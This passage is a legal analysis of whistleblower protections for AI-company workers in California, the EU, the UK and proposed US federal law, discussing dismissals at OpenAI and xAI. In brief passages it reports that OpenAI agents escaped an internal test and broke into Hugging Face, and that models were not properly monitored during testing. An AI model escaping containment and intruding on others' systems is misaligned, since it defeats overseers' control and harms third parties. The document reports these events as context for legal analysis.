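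The letter also said that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the letter, which cited *The New York Times*. These two employees have a clearer claim to a protected disclosure than the three researchers do, because they took a specific problem to people with the power to fix it. Alabama's subpoena had already ordered OpenAI to name everyone who had complained about the safety of model testing, so state investigators may well have their names.

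Casar's letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI faces no penalty for ignoring it. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath but needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to make it happen. Casar had written to OpenAI before, and the company replied to that earlier letter on 31 August, a week late and without mentioning the two employees' warnings. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he said OpenAI's answers, like Anthropic's, fell short of the transparency he had asked for.

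Juries tend to distrust an employer whose explanation changes, so anything specific that OpenAI tells Congress about the dismissals would limit what it could later say at trial. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to keep any reply short.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and worked on the systems that train its chatbot, Grok. He says he warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards Kim asked for. In September 2025 Ba dismissed him, days before Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders. Kim sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026.

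Claims Journal reported that Kim claims retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law and has not said how much money he is seeking. An employment law firm's article, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, discusses the retaliation claim under section 1102.5. The wrongful discharge claim falls under the *Petermann* line of cases. Kim cannot rely on SB 53 because its whistleblower chapter took effect after he was dismissed.

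The companies have said little, and neither responded to Reuters when Kim sued. In October, a SpaceX manager told the New York City Council that she did not know about Kim's dismissal. Speaker Julie Menin later told reporters that she believed the witness was lying under oath (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). But a senior manager for government relations may really not have known why another part of the company dismissed an engineer a year earlier, and her answer gives a jury no evidence of Ba's motive.

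State law already clearly protects workers who complain internally, though the law firm's article suggests that a win for Kim could confirm this. Section 1102.5 covers reports to managers, and in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) the state's Supreme Court held that a report counts even if the manager already knew about the violation.

Kim's harder task is to show that he reported lawbreaking. He alleges in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. His lawyers seem to have chosen those words with section 1102.5 in mind. xAI could answer that he was predicting violations, while the law protects people who disclose them, and that releasing a chatbot with weak safeguards did not break any weapons law in 2025.

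Section 1102.5's protection for refusing to take part in unlawful activity may suit Kim better. Kang reports that Kim says the company pressed him to bypass safety features. If he can connect one of those features to a legal duty and show that he refused to bypass it, he does not have to argue over predictions.

The timing is Kim's best evidence of motive. A dismissal days before a presentation suggests that someone did not want the presentation to happen, and the law protects workers whose employer believes they are about to give information to people with authority to act on it. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts, though the employer can rebut this. The timing is weaker evidence if xAI has older records of complaints about Kim's work. No ruling in the case is publicly known.

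### The executive dismissed in January

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her raising concerns about children's safety and objecting to a risky product launch, reportedly of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it dismissed her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

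An objection to a product is not automatically a protected disclosure. California makes it a crime to knowingly distribute sexual material that is harmful to minors without taking reasonable care to check their age. A warning that the age checks would fail could therefore be a report of a likely violation, but a warning that the launch would damage the company's reputation could not. SB 53 would not protect either warning, because the harm she feared is outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

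OpenAI also gave a different kind of explanation for her dismissal than it gave for the three researchers. A company has a legal duty to deal with discrimination, and an accusation by a colleague has no obvious connection to an argument about a launch. If the accusation was well founded and OpenAI dismisses other managers for similar conduct, it has a good defence even under section 1102.6. Her lawyer would want to know when the colleague complained, who started the investigation, and whether the people who decided to dismiss her were the ones she had opposed.

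Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove that her dismissal was retaliation, and an outsider indeed cannot tell. But if her objections were protected, she would only have to show that they contributed to her dismissal, not that the accusation was false or that retaliation was the main reason. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. She is not publicly known to have sued, and without a lawsuit she cannot compel the company to hand over its internal messages.

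### If a subpoena came next

A subpoena would not make an earlier dismissal illegal, because judges look at what the employer knew and did at the time. Korbak therefore could not turn his conversations with METR into protected disclosures by repeating them under oath. Similarly, Kim's testimony to the Council in October 2026 cannot have caused his dismissal 13 months earlier.

If California's Attorney General ordered the three researchers to testify about the Hugging Face incident, their confidentiality agreements would not normally excuse them from answering. If OpenAI sued, they would have a much stronger defence for that testimony than for voluntary disclosures. The Attorney General could ask exactly what they told METR and Greenblatt. They would have to leave out confidential discussions with OpenAI's lawyers, which may include parts of the investigation that led to their dismissal.

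The executive dismissed in January could become a witness in one of the lawsuits over ChatGPT and children. OpenAI's lawyers could then ask about the discrimination finding to suggest that she resented the company. She could again deny the discrimination in reply, with far less fear of a defamation claim than in an interview.

A subpoena might matter more for the two employees who warned executives about monitoring, if they still work at OpenAI. If they testified to a public body about a suspected violation of law, section 1102.5 would protect the testimony itself. If OpenAI then dismissed them, the order of events would support their retaliation claim, and the company would find it hard to deny knowing about the testimony.

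### Deadlines and remedies

A dismissed worker in California can usually bring more than one claim, and each has its own deadline:

| Claim | Time limit | What the worker must show about motive | What the worker can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5, in court | Three years; one year for the penalty | The disclosure was a contributing factor | Lost pay, damages for distress, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
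| Wrongful discharge against public policy | Two years | The protected conduct was a substantial motivating reason | Lost pay, damages for distress, sometimes punitive damages |
| SB 53, in court | None stated; probably three years | The disclosure was a contributing factor | Court orders, legal fees, possibly damages under other laws |
| Complaint to the state's Labor Commissioner | One year | Depends on the law that the employer broke | The job back, lost pay with interest |

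Kim sued about nine months after his dismissal, within every time limit that applied to him. The three OpenAI researchers have until about the end of September 2027 to use the free complaint process or seek the penalty, and longer to pursue their other legal options.

Lost pay can be very large in this industry because it may include unvested equity. But a court subtracts what the worker earns, or reasonably could earn, in a new job. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in June 2026, so his lawyers will probably focus on his lost shares rather than his salary.

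### Arbitration and the cost of a claim

Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 bans arbitration clauses. California passed a law in 2019 to stop employers from making new staff sign them, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that federal arbitration law overrides it. The ban in Sarbanes-Oxley does not help OpenAI's former staff, or Kim, because xAI was not part of a listed company when it dismissed him. It is not publicly known whether any of them signed an arbitration clause.

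An arbitrator should apply the same two-step test as a judge. Under *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), a California employer that requires arbitration must pay the arbitrator's fees, allow the worker enough access to evidence, and leave all the usual remedies available. But the hearing is still private, and a public one may matter more to a safety researcher than the money, since other staff and lawmakers could learn from the evidence.

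Most dismissed workers cannot afford to pay a lawyer by the hour through a trial. Lawyers for employees often work for a share of the award instead, commonly a third or more, and turn away cases that look weak or small. Section 1102.5 helps by letting a judge order the employer to pay a successful worker's legal fees. It does not give employers who win the same right, although a worker who loses may still owe some of the employer's court costs.

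The process is also slow. In an earlier case, AI researcher Satrajit Chatterjee sued Google in the same county court in May 2022, alleging that the company had dismissed him for blowing the whistle. He brought claims under section 1102.5 and for wrongful termination. Nine months later, the court had not set a trial date, according to his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023).

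Nobody publishes a reliable success rate for section 1102.5 claims, and there are far too few AI cases to calculate one. The nearest evidence is an old study by Richard Moberly, a law professor, of the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. It found that workers won only 3.6 per cent of the cases that OSHA decided and 6.5 per cent of those that administrative judges decided, even though the law used the contributing-factor test. Many lost because they had missed a deadline or because the law did not cover their employer or what they reported, so officials often never considered motive.

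Alexander Colvin, who studies employment disputes, examined arbitration cases from 2003 to 2007 and found that employees won about 21 per cent of those that ended in an award, with a median award of $36,500. Employees won more often in court trials, but judges had dismissed many of the weaker cases before trial. Neither study measures the value of private settlements, which end a large share of employment claims and often include a new confidentiality clause.

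## Witnesses and whistleblowers in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union law protects a much wider range of workers than California's SB 53, including self-employed testers. But it was written for people who report wrongdoing, and it is less clear how far it protects someone who only answers questions. The United Kingdom has a narrower whistleblower law but stronger rules protecting people who give evidence to its Parliament.

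### The EU Whistleblower Directive

EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) contains the main EU law, usually known as the Whistleblower Directive. A directive tells EU governments what their national laws must achieve, and this one gave them until December 2021. A worker qualifies for protection by meeting four conditions:

1. The worker learned the information through work. Employees, self-employed people, contractors' staff, shareholders, directors and trainees all count, as do former staff and job applicants.
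2. The information concerns a breach of EU law in a listed field, such as product safety or data protection. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach, even if it is technically legal.
3. The worker had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the Directive covered it.
4. The worker reported it inside the company, to a public authority or, in some situations, to the public.

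Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within about three months. But workers can go straight to an authority, whereas New York's section 740 usually requires them to try to warn a supervisor first.

The Directive protects a worker who goes public in three situations:

- The worker has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
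- The worker reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- The worker reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

Testimony to politicians probably falls under these stricter rules. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) in *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lists elected officials alongside the media as possible recipients of public disclosures. An engineer in Paris who volunteers evidence to a parliamentary committee may therefore need to report to an authority first, unless the danger is urgent.

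In court, a worker who qualifies has to show only that she made the report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal, a bad reference or the loss of a contract. The judge must then presume retaliation unless the employer proves it had "duly justified grounds". In California, by contrast, the worker must first produce evidence that the report contributed to the dismissal.

The Directive also blocks lawsuits for defamation, breach of secrecy or disclosure of trade secrets, provided the worker had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. It protects a worker who copied documents she had lawful access to, even if her contract forbade copying them. A worker who hacked into a system to get documents can still face prosecution.

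Under the Directive, no contract can remove these rights, including an arbitration agreement signed before a dispute. But workers' protection depends on how well each country has implemented the Directive. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, cite a 2024 European Commission report that found weaknesses in several countries' laws, including their measures against retaliation.

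### Breaches of the AI Act

The Directive has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Article 87 of the act applies the Directive to anyone who reports an infringement. Lawmakers amended much of the act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change, shows no change to Article 87.

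Workers who reported earlier are in a weaker position. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes a notice in which the Commission warned them that they had no legal protection if their employer retaliated over a broken NDA. The AI Whistleblower Initiative disagreed, arguing in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is a product safety law, a category that the Directive already covered.

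Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate the models, keep them secure and reduce systemic risks. Safety staff can therefore report breaches of specific legal duties. For example, an engineer who reports that managers released such a model before the safety team had finished its tests can reasonably believe that the company broke this article.

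These protections still have gaps. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test. The Digital Omnibus also postponed most rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028 (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Until then, someone who reports missing safeguards in one of these systems may not be reporting a breach.

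A worker usually cannot rely on a directive against a private employer, only on the national law that implements it. If a country has not updated its law to mention the AI Act, the worker could argue that Article 87 of the Act protects them anyway, because the Act is a regulation and so applies directly. No court is known to have ruled on this argument.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to one of these companies can use it, including contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Workers can anonymously submit a report and documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the Commission's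 *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, reports that only three staff members receive the submissions. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to give an update within three months, or six at most. People outside the EU can also use the channel. A researcher in San Francisco who does so gets confidentiality but not the Directive's protection from retaliation.

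A worker may find it harder to stay anonymous if the Commission brings a case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (EUR-Lex, 2026) allows a company that receives preliminary findings against it to have outside lawyers and experts inspect the Commission's documents, normally without redactions. The regulation treats anyone who gave the Commission documents voluntarily as having agreed to this. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, and the lawyers may not pass what they read to the company. Still, a worker would be wise to remove names and other identifying details before uploading a file.

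### Answering questions from the Commission or a court

An engineer is unlikely to face direct questioning about a general-purpose model, because the Commission sends its requests for information to the company, which chooses who answers. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* pointed out that the original act gave the Commission no direct power to interview people or take statements, except when it took over the role of a national market regulator.

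The Digital Omnibus created a broader power over AI *systems*, the products that companies build on their models. If the same company made both the model and the system, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, the AI Office can generally inspect the company's premises in the EU, ask staff for explanations and record their answers. The Omnibus does not mention an oath. If the answers are incomplete or wrong, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on the company, but not on the employee who gave them.

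The Directive's protection for the engineer's answers is less certain. It defines a report as any oral or written communication of information about a breach, and its recitals extend protection to people legally required to report. An honest answer that reveals a breach should therefore qualify, but an employer could argue that answering an inspector is not using a reporting channel. The Directive does not protect an answer that reveals no breach. An engineer who expects an inspection could reduce the risk by sending the same information through the AI Office's channel.

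National law mostly governs what happens when a court summons a witness. The EU Whistleblower Directive does not affect national rules on criminal procedure, lawyers' confidentiality or classified information, and it gives witnesses no general immunity. Countries also differ on whether witnesses must reveal trade secrets. Germany's civil procedure code lets a witness decline a question if the answer would reveal one, while an American judge would more often order an answer under a protective order. The authority can disclose the identity of someone who reported before testifying if a court needs it for a fair trial, usually after warning that person.

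### British whistleblower law

The EU Directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, which left the EU before the deadline for implementing it. British workers rely instead on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger.

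In the United Kingdom, the *Employment Rights Act 1996* can protect workers who disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether past, present or likely in the future. As in New York, the danger does not have to break a law, and the act sets no minimum number of casualties. An engineer who tells a manager that an untested model could explain how to make a pathogen has a good claim to protection. Saying only that "the company doesn't take safety seriously" would probably be too vague, because the worker has to disclose information and not just an opinion.

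The conditions for protection become stricter the further a worker takes the information. A worker can tell the employer or a lawyer quite freely. To tell an official body on a government list, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that body's remit. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers*) and members of the House of Commons, who can receive disclosures on subjects assigned to the other listed bodies. But Britain has no general AI regulator, so it may be hard to match a warning about an AI model to a body on the list.

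A disclosure to anyone else, including a journalist, must also be reasonable in the circumstances, and the worker must not make it for personal gain. The worker normally needs a further reason for going outside the organisation, such as having already told the employer. A separate rule relaxes this requirement for exceptionally serious dangers.

Section 43J makes any contract term void so far as it prevents a protected disclosure, so an NDA cannot stop an engineer from making one. The law covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. A dismissed employee can win unlimited compensation, but only if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder to prove than California's requirement that it be a contributing factor. The employee has only seven days to ask for an emergency order that continues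 her pay until the hearing.

### Evidence to Parliament

The Bill of Rights 1689 prevents any court from questioning what people say in UK parliamentary proceedings. This rule, known as parliamentary privilege, covers committee witnesses as well as politicians, whether or not the witnesses took an oath or received a summons. A company therefore cannot sue an engineer in England for defamation or breach of an NDA over what she tells a select committee. The privilege does not cover her if she repeats it to a reporter outside.

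Privilege can also make it harder for the engineer to bring her own claim. If she claimed that her evidence was a protected disclosure, she would need to show that it was reasonable, which an employment tribunal may be unable to examine. The tribunal could examine an earlier email to a manager containing the same information.

Parliament passed the *Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892* after Cambrian Railways dismissed a stationmaster, John Hood, over his evidence to a committee on working hours. The Act covers evidence given, with or without an oath, to royal commissions, committees of either House and other statutory inquiries, but not to courts. Under the text in the Irish Statute Book, anyone who "threatens, or in any way punishes" a witness for giving evidence commits a criminal offence, unless the witness gave the evidence in bad faith.

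The 1892 act carries a maximum sentence of three months in prison, and a court that convicts can order compensation for the lost job and wages. This makes it more suitable for a dismissed committee witness than any of the American criminal laws. But the witness can get this compensation only if there is a conviction, and no AI company is known to have been prosecuted under the act.

A select committee can also treat punishing a witness as contempt of Parliament. In practice, the penalty for this or for ignoring a committee's summons is now little more than public criticism.

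### Changes to the law on British NDAs

The Employment Rights Act 2025 will void any part of a non-disclosure agreement that stops a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination. In a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the government accepted that some workers want confidentiality, and it is deciding when to allow it. Its proposed conditions include independent legal advice and a cooling-off period, according to DLA Piper's *Employment Rights Act*. The consultation closed in July 2026. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, the change will take effect in September 2027 and will not affect existing agreements.

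The change does not protect warnings about unsafe models, so an engineer who gives one will still need to rely on section 43J. Since April 2026, the list of protected subjects has expressly included sexual harassment (CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes*). The government is not known to have proposed any whistleblower protection specific to AI.

### A London employee with a California contract

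The differences between these laws matter most to someone whose employer is in another country. For example, an engineer might live and work in London for an American AI company, under a contract with an NDA and a clause choosing California law. A House of Commons committee and a US Senate committee might both ask her about safety tests that managers skipped.

| | Evidence to the Commons committee | Evidence to the Senate committee |
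|---|---|---|
| Can the committee compel her while she is in London? | Yes, though the penalties are weak | Not easily |
| Can the company sue her in England? | No, because of parliamentary privilege | Possibly; parliamentary privilege does not apply |
| Can it sue her in California? | Possibly; a California judge need not apply British privilege | A tort claim would probably fail, but a contract claim might not |
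| Does British employment law protect her? | Yes, if she meets the conditions for telling an MP or the public | Yes, but only if she meets the stricter conditions for telling the public |
| Does American employment law protect her? | Very unlikely | Unlikely, because she works abroad |
| Which criminal law covers threats? | The 1892 act | 18 U.S.C. 1512 |

She keeps her British employment rights even though California law governs her contract, because the Employment Rights Act applies whatever the governing law. The Act also covers dangers outside the United Kingdom. She would improve her position by giving her employer the same information before the Senate hearing, since having done so is one of the accepted reasons for telling someone else.

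American employment protections are less likely to apply abroad. Sarbanes-Oxley's protection for information given to Congress would probably not cover a technology worker in London, because she works outside the United States. California's section 1102.5 probably would not cover her either, even if her contract chooses California law. However, Congress expressly applied section 1512, the federal law on witness tampering, outside the United States, so a manager who threatened her over a Senate hearing could face prosecution in the United States.

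An American judge may not accept a British order as a reason for disclosing confidential documents. In 2018 a Commons committee made Ted Kramer, an American software developer visiting London, hand over Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. The California judge was angry and ordered Kramer to surrender his laptop for examination. A court's secrecy order is harder to override than an NDA. The American public policy that protects testimony from NDAs would help the London engineer, but no California court is known to have applied that policy to evidence for a foreign parliament.

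If a worker in London flies to Washington, the Senate committee can serve her with a subpoena there, which would give her a much better answer to a claim that she broke the NDA voluntarily. If she testifies by video from London, she is in effect a volunteer. The company could also take her to arbitration, as Meta did with Sarah Wynn-Williams, and ask an English court to enforce the result. She could reply that section 43J makes her promise of silence void. But neither country's rules on testimony would make it easy for her to recover American shares that the company refused to let her sell.

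The EU Directive would not help her in London, although she could still use the AI Office's channel. On Koivula and Koch's reading, the Directive would protect her for reporting AI Act breaches if she moved to the company's Dublin office, even under the same California contract.

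## The federal AI whistleblower bills, 2025 to 2026

Congress had not passed a whistleblower law for AI workers by early December 2026. The most developed proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Like British law, it would protect some warnings about dangers that break no law. In June 2026, Grassley offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and a House draft called the Great American AI Act included a narrower whistleblower section.

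### What a worker could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers two kinds of problem. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means, even if nobody has done so. William Saunders's 2024 testimony that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have taken the company's best models would fit this definition almost perfectly. But the technology must be roughly as capable as the best systems of its time, so a warning about an old model's weights might not count.

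This definition also concerns the theft of AI, not harm that AI causes. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, no thief acquired them. An engineer who had predicted that escape would need the bill's second category, an "AI violation", which means either of two things:

- a violation of any federal law that relates to developing, deploying or using AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

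Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley and most state laws, the bill protects employees who disclose a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe this provision as protecting employees who disclose the danger itself, but the text is a little narrower. A researcher who tells a senator "This model can explain how to make a pathogen" has described a danger, but she has described a failure to respond only if she adds something like "Managers knew, and released it before the safety team had finished its tests."

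As under Sarbanes-Oxley, she needs only a reasonable belief, not proof.

The bill's definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. This exclusion probably does not apply to a chatbot sold on its own, because the AI is the product. But a company that builds the same model into its office software might argue that the bill would not protect a warning about that version. The worker could reply that the underlying model is still covered, and that another part of the definition includes machine learning techniques in general.

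### Who could report, and to whom

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike California's SB 53, it has no computing threshold and covers workers whether or not their jobs involve safety. A sales engineer at a small start-up would have the same rights as a safety researcher at OpenAI.

The bill defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays the worker for work. This leaves some doubt about whether an AI company is the employer of testers who are paid by a staffing firm. The testers could argue that the bill also forbids indirect retaliation. Unpaid nonprofit directors, such as OpenAI once had, would probably have no claim.

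Workers could take a report to:

- the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or deal with the problem.

The bill does not expressly require the agency to be federal, so a report to a state attorney general's office may qualify. State legislatures, city councils, reporters and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list. So Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR would have had no more protection under this bill than under California law, although anything he told his managers about a neglected danger might have had more.

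A separate clause of the bill protects a worker who testifies or assists in an investigation by Congress, or in an investigation, lawsuit or administrative case conducted or brought by the Justice Department or an appropriate agency. The testimony must relate to a vulnerability or violation of the kind the worker could have reported. The protection applies whether or not the witness is subpoenaed or under oath.

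This wording closely resembles Dodd-Frank's and, like it, leaves out testimony in lawsuits between private parties. Sarbanes-Oxley is broader in this respect because it also covers testimony in cases that private investors bring.

### From complaint to court

Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, which would follow procedures borrowed from an aviation whistleblower law. Those procedures use the same contributing-factor test as Sarbanes-Oxley. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the worker could move the case to federal court, with a jury, as Sarbanes-Oxley also allows.

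Under the bills, a worker who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal and expert witness fees. An engineer who had complained only to her manager could get the double back pay, which under Dodd-Frank is available only to someone who has reported to the SEC.

The bill gives workers up to six years to sue, or three years from when they learned the key facts, with a maximum of ten years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, count this among the bill's strengths. But those limits apply only to the lawsuit, and a worker must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint, and the aviation law that supplies the procedure allows 90 days. Unless Congress adds a longer period, an employer could argue that a researcher who spent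 four months negotiating severance before complaining had lost her claim.

No contract could waive or alter the worker's rights, and an agreement to arbitrate or mediate first could not stop the worker from going to the Labor Department or to court. This would matter a great deal to OpenAI workers, who may have to arbitrate if they rely on California law.

The bill's effect on a lawsuit over an NDA is less clear. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of employment or "post-employment", and it protects only a "lawful act" by the worker. A company could argue that breaking a contract is not lawful and that suing over the breach is not discrimination. A judge would probably reject this, since otherwise an NDA could take away the right to report, which no contract can waive under the bill. Still, a sentence naming confidentiality agreements would save the first whistleblower from litigating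 the point.

### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Last confirmed step |
|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Introduced on 15 May 2025; sent to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions |
| H.R. 3460, its companion in the House | Introduced; no further progress by June 2026 |
| Senate Amendment 6115 to the defence bill | Submitted on 24 June 2026; no vote confirmed |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 |

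Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to a different committee, so he cannot schedule a vote on it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House companion. In June, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both versions only as introduced. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

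This is one reason to attach a proposal to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, submitted Amendment 6115, one of more than 230 amendments to the bill that senators submitted that day (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which meant that a senator could still call it up for a vote later.

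Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment nearly identical to S. 1792. They also say it extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

The final defence text is a separate document, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Its nine divisions cover forests and water projects as well as the armed forces, and the last is called "Other Matters". Whether negotiators kept Grassley's provision is unconfirmed. The table of contents is not enough to tell, because a whistleblower section could appear in several divisions under a heading that does not mention AI. A worker would need to find the section in the version that becomes law before relying on it.

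The Great American AI Act is at an earlier stage. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft, which invites comments and has no legal force. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought it unlikely to pass committee or the House because some in industry and Congress opposed it.

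On 23 July Obernolte introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the draft. The summary by the bill's sponsors lists audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). It is unclear from that list whether the bill also protects whistleblowers.

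### The Great American AI Act's narrower protection

Section 113 of the draft would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office. The remedies, including double back pay, are much the same as in Grassley's bill. The large difference is that the draft would not protect workers who report a danger that doesn't violate federal AI law. Obernolte has put his name to both the broader and the narrower version.

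In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft's lack of effective whistleblower protection a serious defect and Grassley's bill the "gold standard". He argues that protecting only reports of lawbreaking adds little because state laws already protect them, including in California, where most of the relevant employees live. He also notes that Trahan's office has signalled it may be willing to change the section.

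Bullock is right about most California employees but not about contractors. Section 113 of the draft would protect self-employed testers, whom section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code does not cover. The draft would also write duties like SB 53's into federal law, including the duty to follow a published safety framework, so that a worker in any state could report a breach.

Section 121 would override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. General whistleblower laws would survive, but the whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 might not. A safety researcher in California could therefore lose her right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law and, in exchange, gain a federal right to report lawbreaking, most of which she can already report.

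### The case for a federal law

Supporters mainly argue that the law should protect workers who report a danger before it becomes illegal. Twenty-two groups, led by whistleblower and AI organisations, wrote to the committee that controls S. 1792. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes their statement that technology insiders have often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The history of social media supports their argument, since Frances Haugen's lawyers had to present research on teenagers' mental health as evidence of fraud on investors so that the law would cover it.

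Federal whistleblower law for government employees has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. SB 53, by contrast, covers only catastrophic risks.

The second argument for a federal law is that it would protect researchers in every state. A researcher's protection now depends heavily on where she works. If her employer moved her from New York to Texas, she would lose section 740's protection for warnings about dangers that break no law, even if she kept testing the same model.

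The third argument concerns contracts. Grassley's interest grew partly out of OpenAI's exit agreements, and the Senate Judiciary Committee says such agreements discourage disclosures to the government, including Congress. A ban on waivers would let a worker's lawyer give a much firmer answer about these agreements than the public policy cases allow. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, added a national security argument. In a statement from Grassley's office, he said employees have "firsthand knowledge" of practices that may put the public at risk. Officials worried about the theft of American models have reason to want that knowledge.

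### The case against

AI companies seem to have said little publicly against S. 1792, so the strongest objections to it come from reading the bill as an employer's lawyer would.

One objection to the bill is its breadth. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, lists the violations that the bill covers, and none requires the employer to be an AI company. A supermarket worker who reports that scheduling software causes unpaid overtime could claim protection, because federal law governs overtime and the breach relates to the use of AI. Federal wage law already forbids retaliation for that complaint. Congress could answer this objection by limiting the first kind of "AI violation" to companies that develop or sell AI, and would lose little by doing so.

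No federal whistleblower law defines an appropriate response to a danger. A company might delay a launch by two weeks, add a filter, and believe it has responded well, while its safety team thinks the filter is useless. The company cannot know in advance whether it may discipline an employee who takes the dispute to Congress. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an article by the law firm Wiley, makes a related complaint about a separate proposal for a Pentagon programme to report AI incidents. It calls the proposal's definitions "incredibly broad" and warns that such a programme, especially with whistleblower protections, could affect how fast the department adopts AI.

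The reasonable belief test partly addresses the objection about vagueness, but it helps workers more than companies, which have to act before a judge decides whether a worker's belief was reasonable.

The most serious objection to the bill seems to be the risk of leaks. To report a security vulnerability properly, an engineer may have to explain how someone could steal the model. The bill protects her if she sends that explanation to any member of Congress, and it does not require a secure channel. If the report leaks before the weakness is fixed, it could cause the theft it was meant to prevent.

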